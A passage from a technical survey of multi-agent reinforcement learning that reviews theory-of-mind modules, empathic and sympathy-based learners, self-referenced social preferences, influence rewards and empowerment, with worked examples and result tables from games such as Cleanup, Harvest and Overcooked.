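MetaMind won more often than DCWMC in every battle, and more often than MARIE in nine of the 13, mostly by a few points. MAPPO's low scores are probably due to the short training, which favours methods that can train on experience simulated by a world model.

MetaMind's advantage was larger with unfamiliar teammates. When Wang and colleagues replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run and allowed a little adaptation, MetaMind teams won 62.7% of battles, compared with 25.9% for MARIE teams.

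Wang and colleagues did not test MetaMind with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much of this comes from inferring other minds. On nine of the 12 maps for which they list goals, all the agents had the same single goal, so there was no goal to infer. They also note that the method requires observations of what co-players do and assumes that agents share a task structure, which may not hold among opponents.

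#### How errors compound

Each imagined step starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate. Suppose an agent predicts each co-player's action correctly 95% of the time. With one co-player, the chance that an imagined sequence contains no mistakes is 77% after five steps (0.95⁵) and 46% after fifteen. With four co-players, the chances are 36% and 5%.

A mistake also changes the state from which later predictions start. If every step adds an error ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the error after H steps is

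ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

With L = 1.2, this is about 7ε after five steps and 72ε after fifteen. With L = 0.8, it never exceeds 5ε. Replanning after every real step limits the effect of these errors, because the agent carries out only the first action of each plan. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, win rates generally rose as the imagined horizon grew from 5 to 15 steps. They attribute the smaller improvement from 15 to 20 steps to compounding errors.

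A short horizon can also miss harm that develops slowly. An agent in Harvest that imagines only 15 steps ahead may empty a patch without predicting how many apples the others will lose over the rest of the episode as a result. The final term Q covers later steps, but it estimates only the agent's own return.

#### A proposal without experiments

In a paper from the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Tomas Leroy-Stone proposes a teammate-conditioned world model. It splits the internal state into one part for the environment, which learns to reconstruct observations, and one for the teammate, which learns to predict the teammate's next action. The actor and the critic receive both parts, and the agent could practise with many kinds of imagined teammate by varying the second. Leroy-Stone presents this as a concept and reports no experiments, so there is no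 evidence yet that the split helps.

### Does better prediction improve cooperation?

ToM2Vec offers a fairly direct test, because its loss rewards only prediction and never a good score in the game. This table sets the accuracy of several methods' answers about their Overcooked partner beside their average score in the game:

| Method | Partner's belief about the agent, % | Partner's aim, % | Partner's next action, % | Game score |
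|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.7 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 94.7 |
| Majority vote over three lines of reasoning | 44.0 | 54.7 | 57.7 | 98.7 |
| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 46.7 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 97.6 |
| Adaptive ToM | 45.7 | 60.3 | 60.0 | 98.9 |
| ToM2Vec | 52.3 | 62.3 | 64.0 | 106.7 |

The method that predicted its partner best also cooperated best. Training with words improved prediction by five to six points but added only 2.9 points to the game score. Majority voting, which doesn't model the partner, added 4.0. So an agent can predict its partner better but make little use of the predictions, and it can also play better for other reasons. In a false-belief test with ingredients hidden in cupboards, majority voting and ToM2Vec both scored 88%, although their game scores were eight points apart.

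Ni and colleagues also found that choosing the right action more often does not always lead to a higher score. They measured how often each method, when paired with a given partner, took the same action as a cook that had trained with that partner. CBPR, a rival method, matched the cook more often than their own method did but had a lower average score. This measure counts all actions equally, although some matter much more than others.

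Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, whose paper also appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, measured whether an agent relies on a model of its partner at all. They replaced the partner halfway through an Overcooked episode with another that the agent also knew from training. An agent that had adapted to the first partner should then do worse, while one that treats everyone alike should hardly notice. They trained an agent on each of five partner populations:

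| Population | Loss of return after the swap | Score with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 32.8 | 0.51 |
| FCP | 11.8 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 9.8 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 6.6 | 0.46 |
| QD | −8.6 | 0.24 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.7. With only five populations, random rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time, so the evidence is weak. The QD population had the most varied behaviour but produced the worst agent, probably because the agent learned to ignore its partners instead of adapting to them.

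### Prediction without concern

Predicting what other agents want does not give an agent a reason to treat them well. SOM, MetaMind and the method of Ni et al. use inferred goals and intentions only to help the agent maximise its return. In most of the tests above, maximising that return also benefited the other players, because they all shared one reward.

Theory-of-mind modules can also help agents compete. Raileanu and colleagues also tested SOM in a game where two players compete for ingredients and only one can complete its recipe. SOM agents used goal inference to win about 75% to 80% of games against agents without it. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested ToM2Vec in Decrypto, where a player sends coded clues to a teammate while an interceptor tries to break the code. Training raised the teammate's success rate from 10.4% to 14.8%, and the interceptor's from 87.4% to 93.5%.

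Better prediction can even make a selfish agent more harmful. In the corridor described earlier, blocking earned the first robot 5 and yielding earned it 3. Suppose that blocking a robot that refuses to stop causes a crash, which leaves the first robot with −4. If the other robot stops with probability q, blocking is worthwhile only when

5q − 4(1 − q) > 3

or q > 7/9. A robot that knows only that half of the others stop will yield to all of them and earn 3. A robot that can predict each one will block those that stop and yield to the rest, for an average of 4. Each robot it blocks gets −1 instead of 6. The robots that lose are the ones that give way.

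An agent with a social preference can put the same prediction to better use, and a Bayesian agent that cooperates with its own kind uses such inferences to decide whom to help. But a considerate agent needs to know more than another agent's goal. A delivery robot may correctly infer that a pedestrian wants to cross the street without knowing whether waiting would delay that person by a few seconds or make them miss the last train home.

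## Judging how others fare when their rewards are hidden

The social preferences described so far depend on co-players' rewards, which a simulator provides but which are rarely available elsewhere. Mohamed and colleagues point out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another, and that people cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else.

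An agent can estimate how others are doing in two ways. It can infer their rewards from what they do (inverse reinforcement learning), or it can observe what happens to them and judge that with a model of its own reward or value (self-reference).

### Empathic DQN

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a Q-learner whose Q-function is a neural network. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, adapted it to an agent that shares its environment with another agent whose rewards it does not know. They took the idea from the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. At each step, the learner does the following:

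1. It picks the action with the highest value under an empathic Q-function, Q_emp, and observes its own reward r and the next state s′.
2. It updates an ordinary, selfish Q-function towards y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
3. It constructs a swapped state, s_swap, which is the same as s′ except that the two agents have traded places.
4. It computes max Q(s_swap, a′), the return it would expect for itself if it stood where the other agent now stands.
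5. It updates Q_emp towards βy + (1 − β) · γ max Q(s_swap, a′).

The selfishness weight β runs from 0 to 1. At β = 1 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at β = 0 the learner considers only the other agent's estimated value.

Suppose driving straight on is worth 10 to a robot but leaves a cat in a spot the robot would value at 2. Going around is worth 9 and leaves the cat in a spot the robot would value at 10. The robot goes around if 9β + 10(1 − β) > 10β + 2(1 − β), that is, if β < 8/9.

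Step 5 uses the selfish Q-function for both agents, so the learner evaluates the swapped state as if it would act selfishly from then on. Harm that develops slowly therefore counts only if the learner itself would already expect to do badly in the next state.

In the first experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot gets 1 point for every step it stays in operation, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the cat harms the robot, but continues without the cat if the robot harms it. The robot's reward includes no penalty for harming the cat, but the robot learns from its own collisions that being harmed is bad.

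The selfish robot often harmed the cat, because it was the only danger in the room and the robot was safe once the cat was gone. Robots with a lower selfishness weight harmed the cat less. They also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, although they eventually found ways to survive without hurting it.

In the second experiment, a robot shares nine batteries with a human who also moves at random. Each earns 1 point for the first battery they collect, 0.9 for the second, and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4 points, while a split of five and four earns the pair 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 in total. The selfish robot hoarded batteries. The division was most equal at β = 0.5, and at β = 0.25 the robot took fewer than the human.

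Both experiments depend on help that a real robot would not have. Bussmann and his co-authors hand-coded the step that finds the other agent and constructs the swapped state. The robot sees only a 5 × 5 area around itself, but this code swaps it with the cat even when the cat is outside that area, so the code needs access to the position of everything. The method also considers only one other agent.

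Bussmann and colleagues expected some rewards to transfer to other agents better than others. Physical damage is bad for most bodies, but plugging into a wall socket benefits a robot and not a cat. One of their suggestions is to project only negative rewards onto others, which they call the silver rule: do not do to others what you would not want done to you. A platinum rule would treat others as they themselves want, which requires the agent to learn what they want.

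### Inverse reinforcement learning and the sympathy framework

The difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even unlimited observations would not settle the matter. Behaviour alone determines a reward only up to a potential, an arbitrary number Φ(s) for each state. For any choice of Φ, the reward

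r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r, because whatever it adds when an agent enters a state it takes away again when the agent leaves.

The potential does change how good each state appears, since V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Suppose a person's expected return is 10 in one room and 4 in another. If Φ is 8 in the first room and 0 in the second, the values become 2 and 4. The person would behave identically under both rewards, but a robot that used these values to decide where to leave the person would choose a different room under each. Rewards that score the state an agent leaves behind, like the one in *Be Considerate*, can have this problem.

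Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used inverse reinforcement learning to build a considerate agent. The learner shares its environment with one other agent, which follows a fixed policy, and it can observe that agent's actions but not its rewards. While training, the learner does four things:

1. It fits a Q-function, Q_other, that gives high values to the actions the other agent takes.
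2. It rearranges the Bellman equation to obtain rewards, r_other = Q_other(s, a) − γ max Q_other(s′, a′), and expresses them as points for events such as eating a pellet.
3. It rescales these points so that their absolute values have the same sum as its own.
4. It learns from the mixed reward βr + (1 − β)r_other.

The weight β depends on the situation:

β = 1/(1 + e^(−cρ))

Here ρ is the other agent's estimated value in the next state minus the learner's own, divided by the largest such gap any available action would have produced. The constant c sets how strongly the learner reacts to ρ. With c = 1, the learner gives its own reward a weight of about 0.27 when an action leaves the other agent much worse off than the learner, 0.5 when both do equally well, and 0.73 when the learner is much worse off. This weighting is meant to stop the learner from, for example, letting a predator eat it because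 the predator would benefit.

In one set of tests the learner was Pac-Man and the other agent was a ghost that chased it. Pac-Man could eat a power pellet and then earn 50 points by harming the ghost. The sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and also won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy to learn. In the smallest maze, β averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pac-Man killed. (The second figure is above the formula's maximum of 0.73, probably because the learner's predictions of the next state were imperfect.)

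In two other games, a door kept the other agent from its pellets. Only the learner could open the door, and the learner lost 1 point for doing so. The sympathetic learner opened the door and still collected its own pellets. Raising c made it open the door more often but lowered its win rate.

The inferred rewards made less sense than the behaviour. In the second-smallest maze, the ghost's inferred reward was −224 for taking an ordinary step, which is worse than the −150 for being eaten. In the first door game, the inferred reward was 10.8 for the open door and only 1.2 for a pellet, although the other agent was after the pellets. In the second door game, it was −2.3 for the door and 3.2 for a pellet. A robot could not rely on such numbers in a situation that the other agent had never faced.

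### The imagination network

An agent that walks from A to B may be drawn to B or trying to get away from A. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to choose between such explanations by referring to the learner's own values. Unlike Empathic DQN, the method allows the other agent to have goals that differ from the learner's. The 2023 preprint illustrates the idea with someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice, but can understand a liquorice eater's enjoyment by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

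The method works as follows:

1. An imagination network takes the state s that the other agent sees and outputs an altered version, the empathetic state s_e.
2. A copy of the learner's own Q-function evaluates the actions available in s_e.
3. Training adjusts the imagination network, but not the Q-function, to reduce (1 − δ) · CE + δ · ‖s − s_e‖. The cross-entropy CE is small when the learner would do in s_e what the other agent did in s. The second term is small when the network has changed little, and δ sets the balance between the two.
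4. The learner uses Q(s_e, a) as its estimate of the other agent's Q-value and derives rewards from it in the same way as the sympathy framework.

Suppose the learner is rewarded for green pellets and the other agent for red ones. The other agent moves left, towards a red pellet. The learner would have moved down from the same position, towards a green one. If the imagination network swaps the two colours, the learner's Q-function also favours moving left. The learner then values a red pellet for the other agent as highly as a green one for itself.

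This produces a single reward function on the same scale as the learner's own by assuming that the other agent values its pellets about as much as the learner values its own. The other agent's behaviour could not confirm this assumption.

Senadeera and colleagues put the network into the sympathy framework and tested it in two games with a door and two in which the agents could harm each other. The table shows how often the learner opened the door, harmed the other agent or won. In the last column, a hand-written rule swaps the pellet colours in place of the network:

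| Game and measure | Selfish | Original sympathy framework | Imagination network | Hand-written swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other agent locked in: door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| One pellet locked away: door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| First harm game: harm | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| First harm game: wins | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Second harm game: harm | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
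| Second harm game: wins | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The figures are for a version of the network that alters the state one feature at a time, and many have a margin of about ±0.15. The network improved most clearly on the original framework in the first harm game, where the original failed to infer that the other agent disliked being harmed. But consideration still lowered the learner's own reward in the second harm game, and the learner left the door closed more than half the time when only one pellet was behind it.

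In another game, the learner could take pellets that were useful only to two other agents. A selfish learner took 2.4 and 1.7 of them per game. With the better version of the imagination network, the learner took 1.8 and 1.1. Relative entropy, an older inverse method, did almost as well, with 1.9 and 1.3.

An advantage of this method is that people can inspect the empathetic states. The learner's own pellets mostly turned into floor in these states, because the other agent ignored them. In the harm games, a button determined which agent could harm the other. The network tended to reverse the button's status, so the learner imagined itself with the other agent's power or weakness.

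Senadeera and colleagues expect the method to fail if the other agent's goals are more varied than the learner's or don't correspond to any of them. For example, a learner that only collects things has no experience that corresponds to another agent's goal of exploring.

### Self-referenced social preferences

In all these experiments a single agent learned while the others followed fixed policies. In a study from October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues instead trained groups in which every agent learns and none can see another's reward. During training each agent receives everyone's observations and actions, but only its own reward. Agent i uses them in four steps:

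1. It fits a reward model fᵢ(o, a, o′) to its own experience, by minimising ½(fᵢ(o, a, o′) − rᵢ)².
2. It applies the same model to what agent j saw and did: r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′).
3. It adds up each agent's estimates in a running total eᵢⱼ that fades over time, as in inequity aversion.
4. It uses these totals in an ordinary social preference, in place of the true rewards.

In Escape Room, for instance, an agent that has gone through the open door learns that this is worth 10 points. When another agent goes through, the model assigns that agent 10 points too. This works in the grid games because each agent's observation is a map centred on itself, so eating an apple looks the same from any agent's position.

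An agent that settles into cleaning the river stops eating apples, so its model could get worse at predicting the reward for eating one. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own steps that brought a reward or penalty and keeps training the model on them. The social preference stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model learns.

Past rewards also give a misleading picture of an agent that has just cleaned the river. It looks poor, although apples will soon grow for it. An optional look-ahead corrects for this:

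xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + w · γVᵢ(oⱼ′), with w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)

Vᵢ is agent i's own critic, so the new term estimates how much reward agent i would expect if it were in j's position. The factor w puts this estimate on the same scale as the running total. It depends on λ, which sets how fast old rewards fade.

#### Changing the reward or the advantage

The estimates can enter either the reward or the advantage. In self-referenced reward, agent i learns from

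uᵢ = rᵢ + Fᵢ(xᵢ)

where F is the social term. A bad estimate then misleads the critic as well as the policy.

In self-referenced advantage, agent i computes an error for every step that agent j takes:

δᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ + γVᵢ(oⱼ′) − Vᵢ(oⱼ)

This measures how much better the step went for j than i's critic would have expected in j's position. Agent i adds up these errors over later steps, with a discount, and standardises the result to obtain a score qᵢⱼ. For a benevolent preference, which simply values the others' average outcome, the weight on agent i's policy update is

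Ψᵢ = qᵢᵢ + α · (average of qᵢⱼ over the other agents)

where qᵢᵢ is i's own standardised advantage. In Harvest, an agent that strips a patch leaves the others in positions that its critic values less. Their scores turn negative, and the action that stripped the patch becomes less likely.

Whether a preference works better in the reward or in the advantage depends on the preference. Inequity aversion worked only in the reward, where an agent loses points for being ahead and can learn to avoid this. In the advantage, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores, so the agent has no incentive to stop being ahead. Agents with inequity aversion in the advantage never got out of Escape Room. A benevolent preference generally did better in the advantage.

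#### Results in Cleanup

The study used groups of five in Escape Room and Cleanup and groups of seven in Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings for each method on three training runs. They then trained new agents with those settings on eight random seeds that had played no part in the choice. These are the Cleanup results, averaged over the eight runs:

| Learner | Apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
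|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| True rewards, benevolent | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| True rewards, inequity-averse | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Self-referenced reward, benevolent | 1,512 | 85 | 0 |
| Self-referenced advantage, benevolent | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Self-referenced reward, inequity-averse, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The group in the last row gathered about 12% fewer apples than the most productive group with true rewards, but its Nash welfare was almost four times as high. Each of its agents ate about a fifth of the apples. Its two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 96% in the more productive group and 40% under an equal split.

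Self-reference does not fully explain this result. When the reward included a benevolent preference, self-referenced agents did almost exactly as well as agents with true rewards and shared just as badly. That suggests the estimates were accurate and that the fairness had another source. The look-ahead is a likely source, because it doubled the output of the self-referenced inequity-averse agents, and the agents with true rewards did not have it. An inequity-averse agent with both true rewards and the look-ahead might have done just as well, but the main comparison does not include one.

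#### Taking turns in Escape Room

In Escape Room, self-referenced agents reached the optimum of 17 points with inequity aversion and averaged 15.7 with a benevolent preference. The look-ahead was often needed to get learning started. Agents that have never seen the door open have no rewards to build a reward model from, but their critics already assign different values to some positions. Self-referenced agents reached the optimum in every group size from two to twelve, though in groups of three or more only two or three of the 16 variants did.

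The same three agents still pulled the lever in every episode. To spread the burden, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running average of everyone's estimated returns from past episodes and reduced the gains of agents that had been ahead. The worst-off agent in an inequity-averse group then gained 1.3 points per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to 13.1.

The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three pull with probability 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or 18%, which matches the observed frequency. A ledger of true returns did not help, because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

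#### Weaker results in Harvest

Self-reference did less well in Harvest:

| Learner | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 30 | 28 |
| True rewards, benevolent | 657 | 6 | 1 |
| True rewards, social value orientation | 744 | 27 | 3 |
| Self-referenced advantage, benevolent | 416 | 36 | 9 |
| Own reward rescaled, others ignored | 302 | 42 | 31 |

The best self-referenced agents doubled the selfish group's return and ate their apples about four times later on average, but agents with true rewards had far higher returns. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward model. It used image features learned for the policy, and the 50-point penalty for being hit by a beam dominated its training. Other combinations did badly, including inequity aversion with true rewards, which had an average collective return of −1,935 because agents fired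 at one another.

Most of the extra production under true rewards went to one agent, which took about 560 of the benevolent group's 657 points, and this makes the self-referenced group look fairer. But the agents with the highest Nash welfare in the table were ones whose only change was that their own reward was rescaled, so high welfare in this game is not evidence that agents care about each other.

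#### Larger groups and partial views

Self-referenced advantage weakens as groups grow because it averages the scores of all the other agents. A benefit to one co-player is divided by four in a group of five, and by eleven in a group of twelve. In Escape Room, benevolent agents of this type earned 31 points in groups of ten, compared with 45 for agents with true rewards, and they earned nothing in groups of twelve. Inequity aversion in the reward reached the optimum there in groups of three to twelve. In Harvest, though, nearly every method with a social preference collapsed in groups of nine.

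The inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead, which had shared well before, gathered no apples in Cleanup when agents could see only a 15 × 15 area around themselves. With the same restricted view, benevolent agents with self-referenced advantage still gathered about 1,280.

Their reward estimates kept a correlation of 0.98 or higher with the true rewards, so the estimates were not at fault. The same agents gathered 111 apples without the look-ahead. Agents with true rewards gathered 573 without the look-ahead and none with it. The look-ahead applies an agent's critic to a co-player's view, which may now show a part of the map that the agent has never seen from that position. An inequity-averse agent then reacts to a nonexistent gap between itself and others.

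### Does empathy follow from learned reward models?

In these methods the designer decides that the agent should apply its own values to others. The essay *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that this can happen without any such decision. Its argument has three steps:

1. A brain cannot experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns a model that predicts rewards from its internal picture of the world.
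2. An efficient picture of the world uses much of the same code for "I am in pain" and "someone like me is in pain", since storing every concept twice would be wasteful.
3. The reward model therefore responds to another's pain partly as if it were the brain's own.

The essay predicts that empathy should be stronger between similar creatures and widespread among mammals. As evidence, it cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food when doing so shocks another rat. It suggests that AI systems with learned reward models might develop some concern for people in the same way, if they represent people's situations much as they represent their own.

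The main objection, from a reader's comment on the essay, is that learning should remove the effect. Suppose an observer's reward model predicts a reward when another person eats chocolate. The observer gets no chocolate, so the model registers an error, and after enough errors it will predict rewards only when the observer gets chocolate. The author agrees that strong training would probably remove the effect, and sees it mainly as a starting signal that evolution or a designer could strengthen. *Against empathy-by-default*, a reply from October 2024, adds that eating chocolate and watching someone else eat it are not very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to situations that have something in common.

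The reward models in the October 2026 study avoid this objection because they train only on the agent's own experience, so training never corrects an agent for crediting a co-player with an apple. This depends on the designers' choice to separate the data by agent, so the study does not show that empathy would arise by default.

### When others want different things

Self-reference gives the right answer only if others value things the same way. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by making apples worth 2 points instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Cleanup. An agent that values apples at 1 point then underestimates how much those two gain from eating them, and those two overestimate how much it gains.

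The self-referenced groups still shared more evenly. The poorest agent earned 101 points with a benevolent preference, compared with 1 under true rewards, and 224 with inequity aversion, compared with 117. But the agents that valued apples more did not eat more of them in any group, even with true rewards. Self-reference did no harm here only because agents that could see the difference in values also ignored it. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from this experiment whether self-reference would mislead an agent that did respond to such differences.

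The test was also mild, because every agent still liked apples. In the kitchen experiment from *Be Considerate*, the next cook had a peanut allergy and the robot did not. A robot that judged the cook's situation by its own experience would see nothing wrong with traces of peanut on the counter, and weighting the cook's welfare more heavily would not change that. Similarly, a delivery robot that can climb steps would regard a blocked wheelchair ramp as a minor nuisance.

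Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle detect such differences, since a cook with an allergy behaves differently around peanuts. But it works only if the other agent's behaviour reflects what it wants. The cat in the Empathic DQN experiment moved at random, so a reward inferred from its behaviour would include no penalty for being harmed. A person who walks across a wet floor without noticing the water would seem not to mind slipping. Self-reference handles both cases better, because it evaluates what happens to others whether or not they act in their own interest.

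Bussmann and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues both propose combining the two approaches, so that the agent first assumes others share its values and corrects that assumption as it observes them. Neither group has tested this. A robot built this way would at first treat peanuts as harmless to everyone, then revise its estimate for a particular cook after seeing that cook avoid them. It would still need another source of information to protect a cook it had never observed.

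## Influence and empowerment

Self-reference and inverse reinforcement learning both estimate how others fare, and those estimates can be wrong. Influence and empowerment measure an agent's effect on others without such an estimate. An influence reward measures how much an agent's action changes what its co-players do. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its own future, and an altruistic agent can try to preserve or increase another agent's empowerment.

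### The influence reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for changing how others act. Agent k learns from

rᵏ = αeᵏ + βcᵏ

where eᵏ is its ordinary reward from the game, cᵏ is its influence, and α and β are weights. For a co-player j, the method computes the influence of an action aᵏ in situation s as follows:

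1. It works out how likely j is to respond in each possible way to the action k took, p(aʲ | aᵏ, s).
2. It replaces aᵏ with other actions that k could have taken, keeps everything else the same, and works out j's response to each.
3. It averages these responses, weighted by how likely k was to take each action: p(aʲ | s) = Σ p(aʲ | ã, s) · p(ã | s), where ã runs over k's possible actions.
4. It measures how far the response to the real action is from this average, and adds up the results for all co-players:

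cᵏ = Σⱼ KL( p(aʲ | aᵏ, s) ‖ p(aʲ | s) )

Suppose a robot either beeps or stays silent, with equal probability. A second robot moves aside with probability 0.9 after a beep and 0.1 after silence, so the average is 0.5. The influence of a beep is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Silence has the same influence. If the second robot ignored the beep, the influence would be 0, and if it always obeyed, the influence would be ln 2, or 0.69. The formula does not include the second robot's reward. The first robot therefore earns the same 0.37 whether the second moves aside onto a charger or off a ledge.

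Averaged over the actions that k might take, the influence equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions:

I(Aᵏ; Aʲ | s) = Σ p(aᵏ | s) · KL( p(aʲ | aᵏ, s) ‖ p(aʲ | s) )

This is how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. An agent that always does the same thing has no influence by this measure, because seeing its action never changes what an observer expects the other agent to do. If the robot beeped 90% of the time, a beep would have an influence of only 0.025 and silence 1.24, and the average would fall from 0.37 to 0.15. The bonus therefore favours agents that vary their behaviour in ways that others respond to.

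### Three experiments

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest with A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of a game in parallel. In the basic version, the training program calculated influence directly from the co-players' policies. Only some agents, the influencers, received the bonus, and they chose their actions first at each step so the others could respond immediately.

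The comparison groups were ordinary A3C agents and agents that could see each other's actions but got no bonus. Seeing the actions helped, and the bonus eventually led to significantly higher collective reward in both games. The best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

In one Cleanup group, the influencer's movements came to signal where apples were. The influencer moved only when going after an apple, while the other agents kept wandering. When it set off towards an apple outside a co-player's view, the co-player could infer that an apple was in that direction and changed its plans. When it did not head for the orchard, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet.

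The second experiment added an explicit communication channel. At every step each agent sent one symbol, which all the others received at the next step. One policy chose the agent's actions and learned only from the game's reward. Another chose its symbols and also received the influence bonus, which here measured how much a symbol changed the listeners' next actions. Agents whose symbol policy learned from the game's reward alone did worse for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, the symbol policy worked best with influence as its only reward. Agents with the bonus also used symbols more consistently to describe their own actions. Listeners responded selectively, and an agent's influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps.

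In their third experiment, Jaques and colleagues removed the need for access to co-players' policies. Each agent trained its own network, a model of other agents, to predict all agents' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the game. The agent used these predictions to estimate its influence, and received the bonus only for co-players it could see, because its predictions for the rest were less accurate. Agents that trained the network without receiving the bonus did better than ordinary A3C agents, and adding the bonus improved results further.

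The table shows the final collective reward. The inequity-averse agents are those of Hughes and colleagues, which could see each other's rewards:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through communication | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version of influence beat ordinary A3C, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The results are for the best settings found in a search, with five random seeds each. Jaques and colleagues left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because a group with one fewer harvester gets a misleadingly high score.

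### Helpful and harmful influence

In a simpler test, one agent started locked in a box. Another could open the box or just collect apples, which never ran out. Ordinary agents never opened the box after training, while agents with the influence bonus opened it in 88% of runs. But the same bonus could also reward locking a free agent in the box, since that would change what the agent did. In Harvest, an agent might gain influence by driving others away with its fining beam.

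Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence each other in uncooperative ways, and that the outcome may depend on the game and on the weight given to influence. They argue that communication channels avoid this problem. A listener can ignore a symbol, and it learns only from the game's reward, so it should respond only if the symbol helps it earn more reward. Consistent with this argument, across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were more open to influence through symbols also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues add that a sender that lies would lose influence over repeated encounters, but that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

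A message can be useful to its listener and still be part of a harmful interaction. In the corridor described earlier, the first robot might signal that it is about to block the second. If a crash would be worse than stopping, the second robot benefits from stopping, but it still ends up much worse off than if the first had yielded. The argument also covers only the listener. A message that leads one agent to the last apples in a patch benefits that agent but hurts everyone else.

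### Later tests

Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. Heemskerk (2020), in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found no conclusive evidence that bonuses of this kind changed the results in Cleanup or Harvest when agents learned with PPO, but did not tune the settings.

*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) also compared influence with other methods without tuning. In Cleanup, influence agents collected 554 points and selfish agents 484. In Harvest with A3C, influence agents collected 476 and selfish agents 622, while with PPO all the methods did about equally well. The best scores, 663 and 686, came from the paper's own method, which works like inequity aversion but multiplies each co-player's reward by an estimate of how different the current situation would be if that co-player had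 been absent. Unlike the influence reward, this method requires access to others' rewards.

Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, tuned each method. In Cleanup, agents rewarded for influence did only slightly better than independent PPO agents and about as well as agents given a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for encountering things it failed to predict. Agents that could see and weigh each other's rewards did better. In Harvest, most methods scored about the same. Training lasted at most one million steps, which may have been too short to test influence fairly, since Jaques and colleagues phased in the influence bonus over 20 million to 350 million steps.

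*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the influence reward depend on the situation, and this version outperformed the original in a cooperative task. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence with curiosity to help groups explore. Overall, influence rewards seem to help some groups coordinate, but the gains depend heavily on the game and the learning method.

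### Empowerment

Empowerment applies mutual information to an agent's own future. In state s it is

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, Sₙ is the state they lead to, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If every action has a certain result, this equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent that could be in any of eight places after three steps has an empowerment of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and an agent locked in a box has ln 1, which is 0. States that the agent reaches by chance do not count. If the wind carries it to one of eight places whatever it does, its empowerment is also 0. Many studies use effective empowerment, which replaces the maximum with the way the agent actually chooses its actions.

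The influence reward gives an agent a form of empowerment over its co-players' actions. An altruistic agent can instead maximise a co-player's empowerment over that co-player's own future. This approach preserves or widens others' options, so the agent does not need to know what they want, whereas *Be Considerate* preserves the returns others can expect.

### Altruism without knowing the goal

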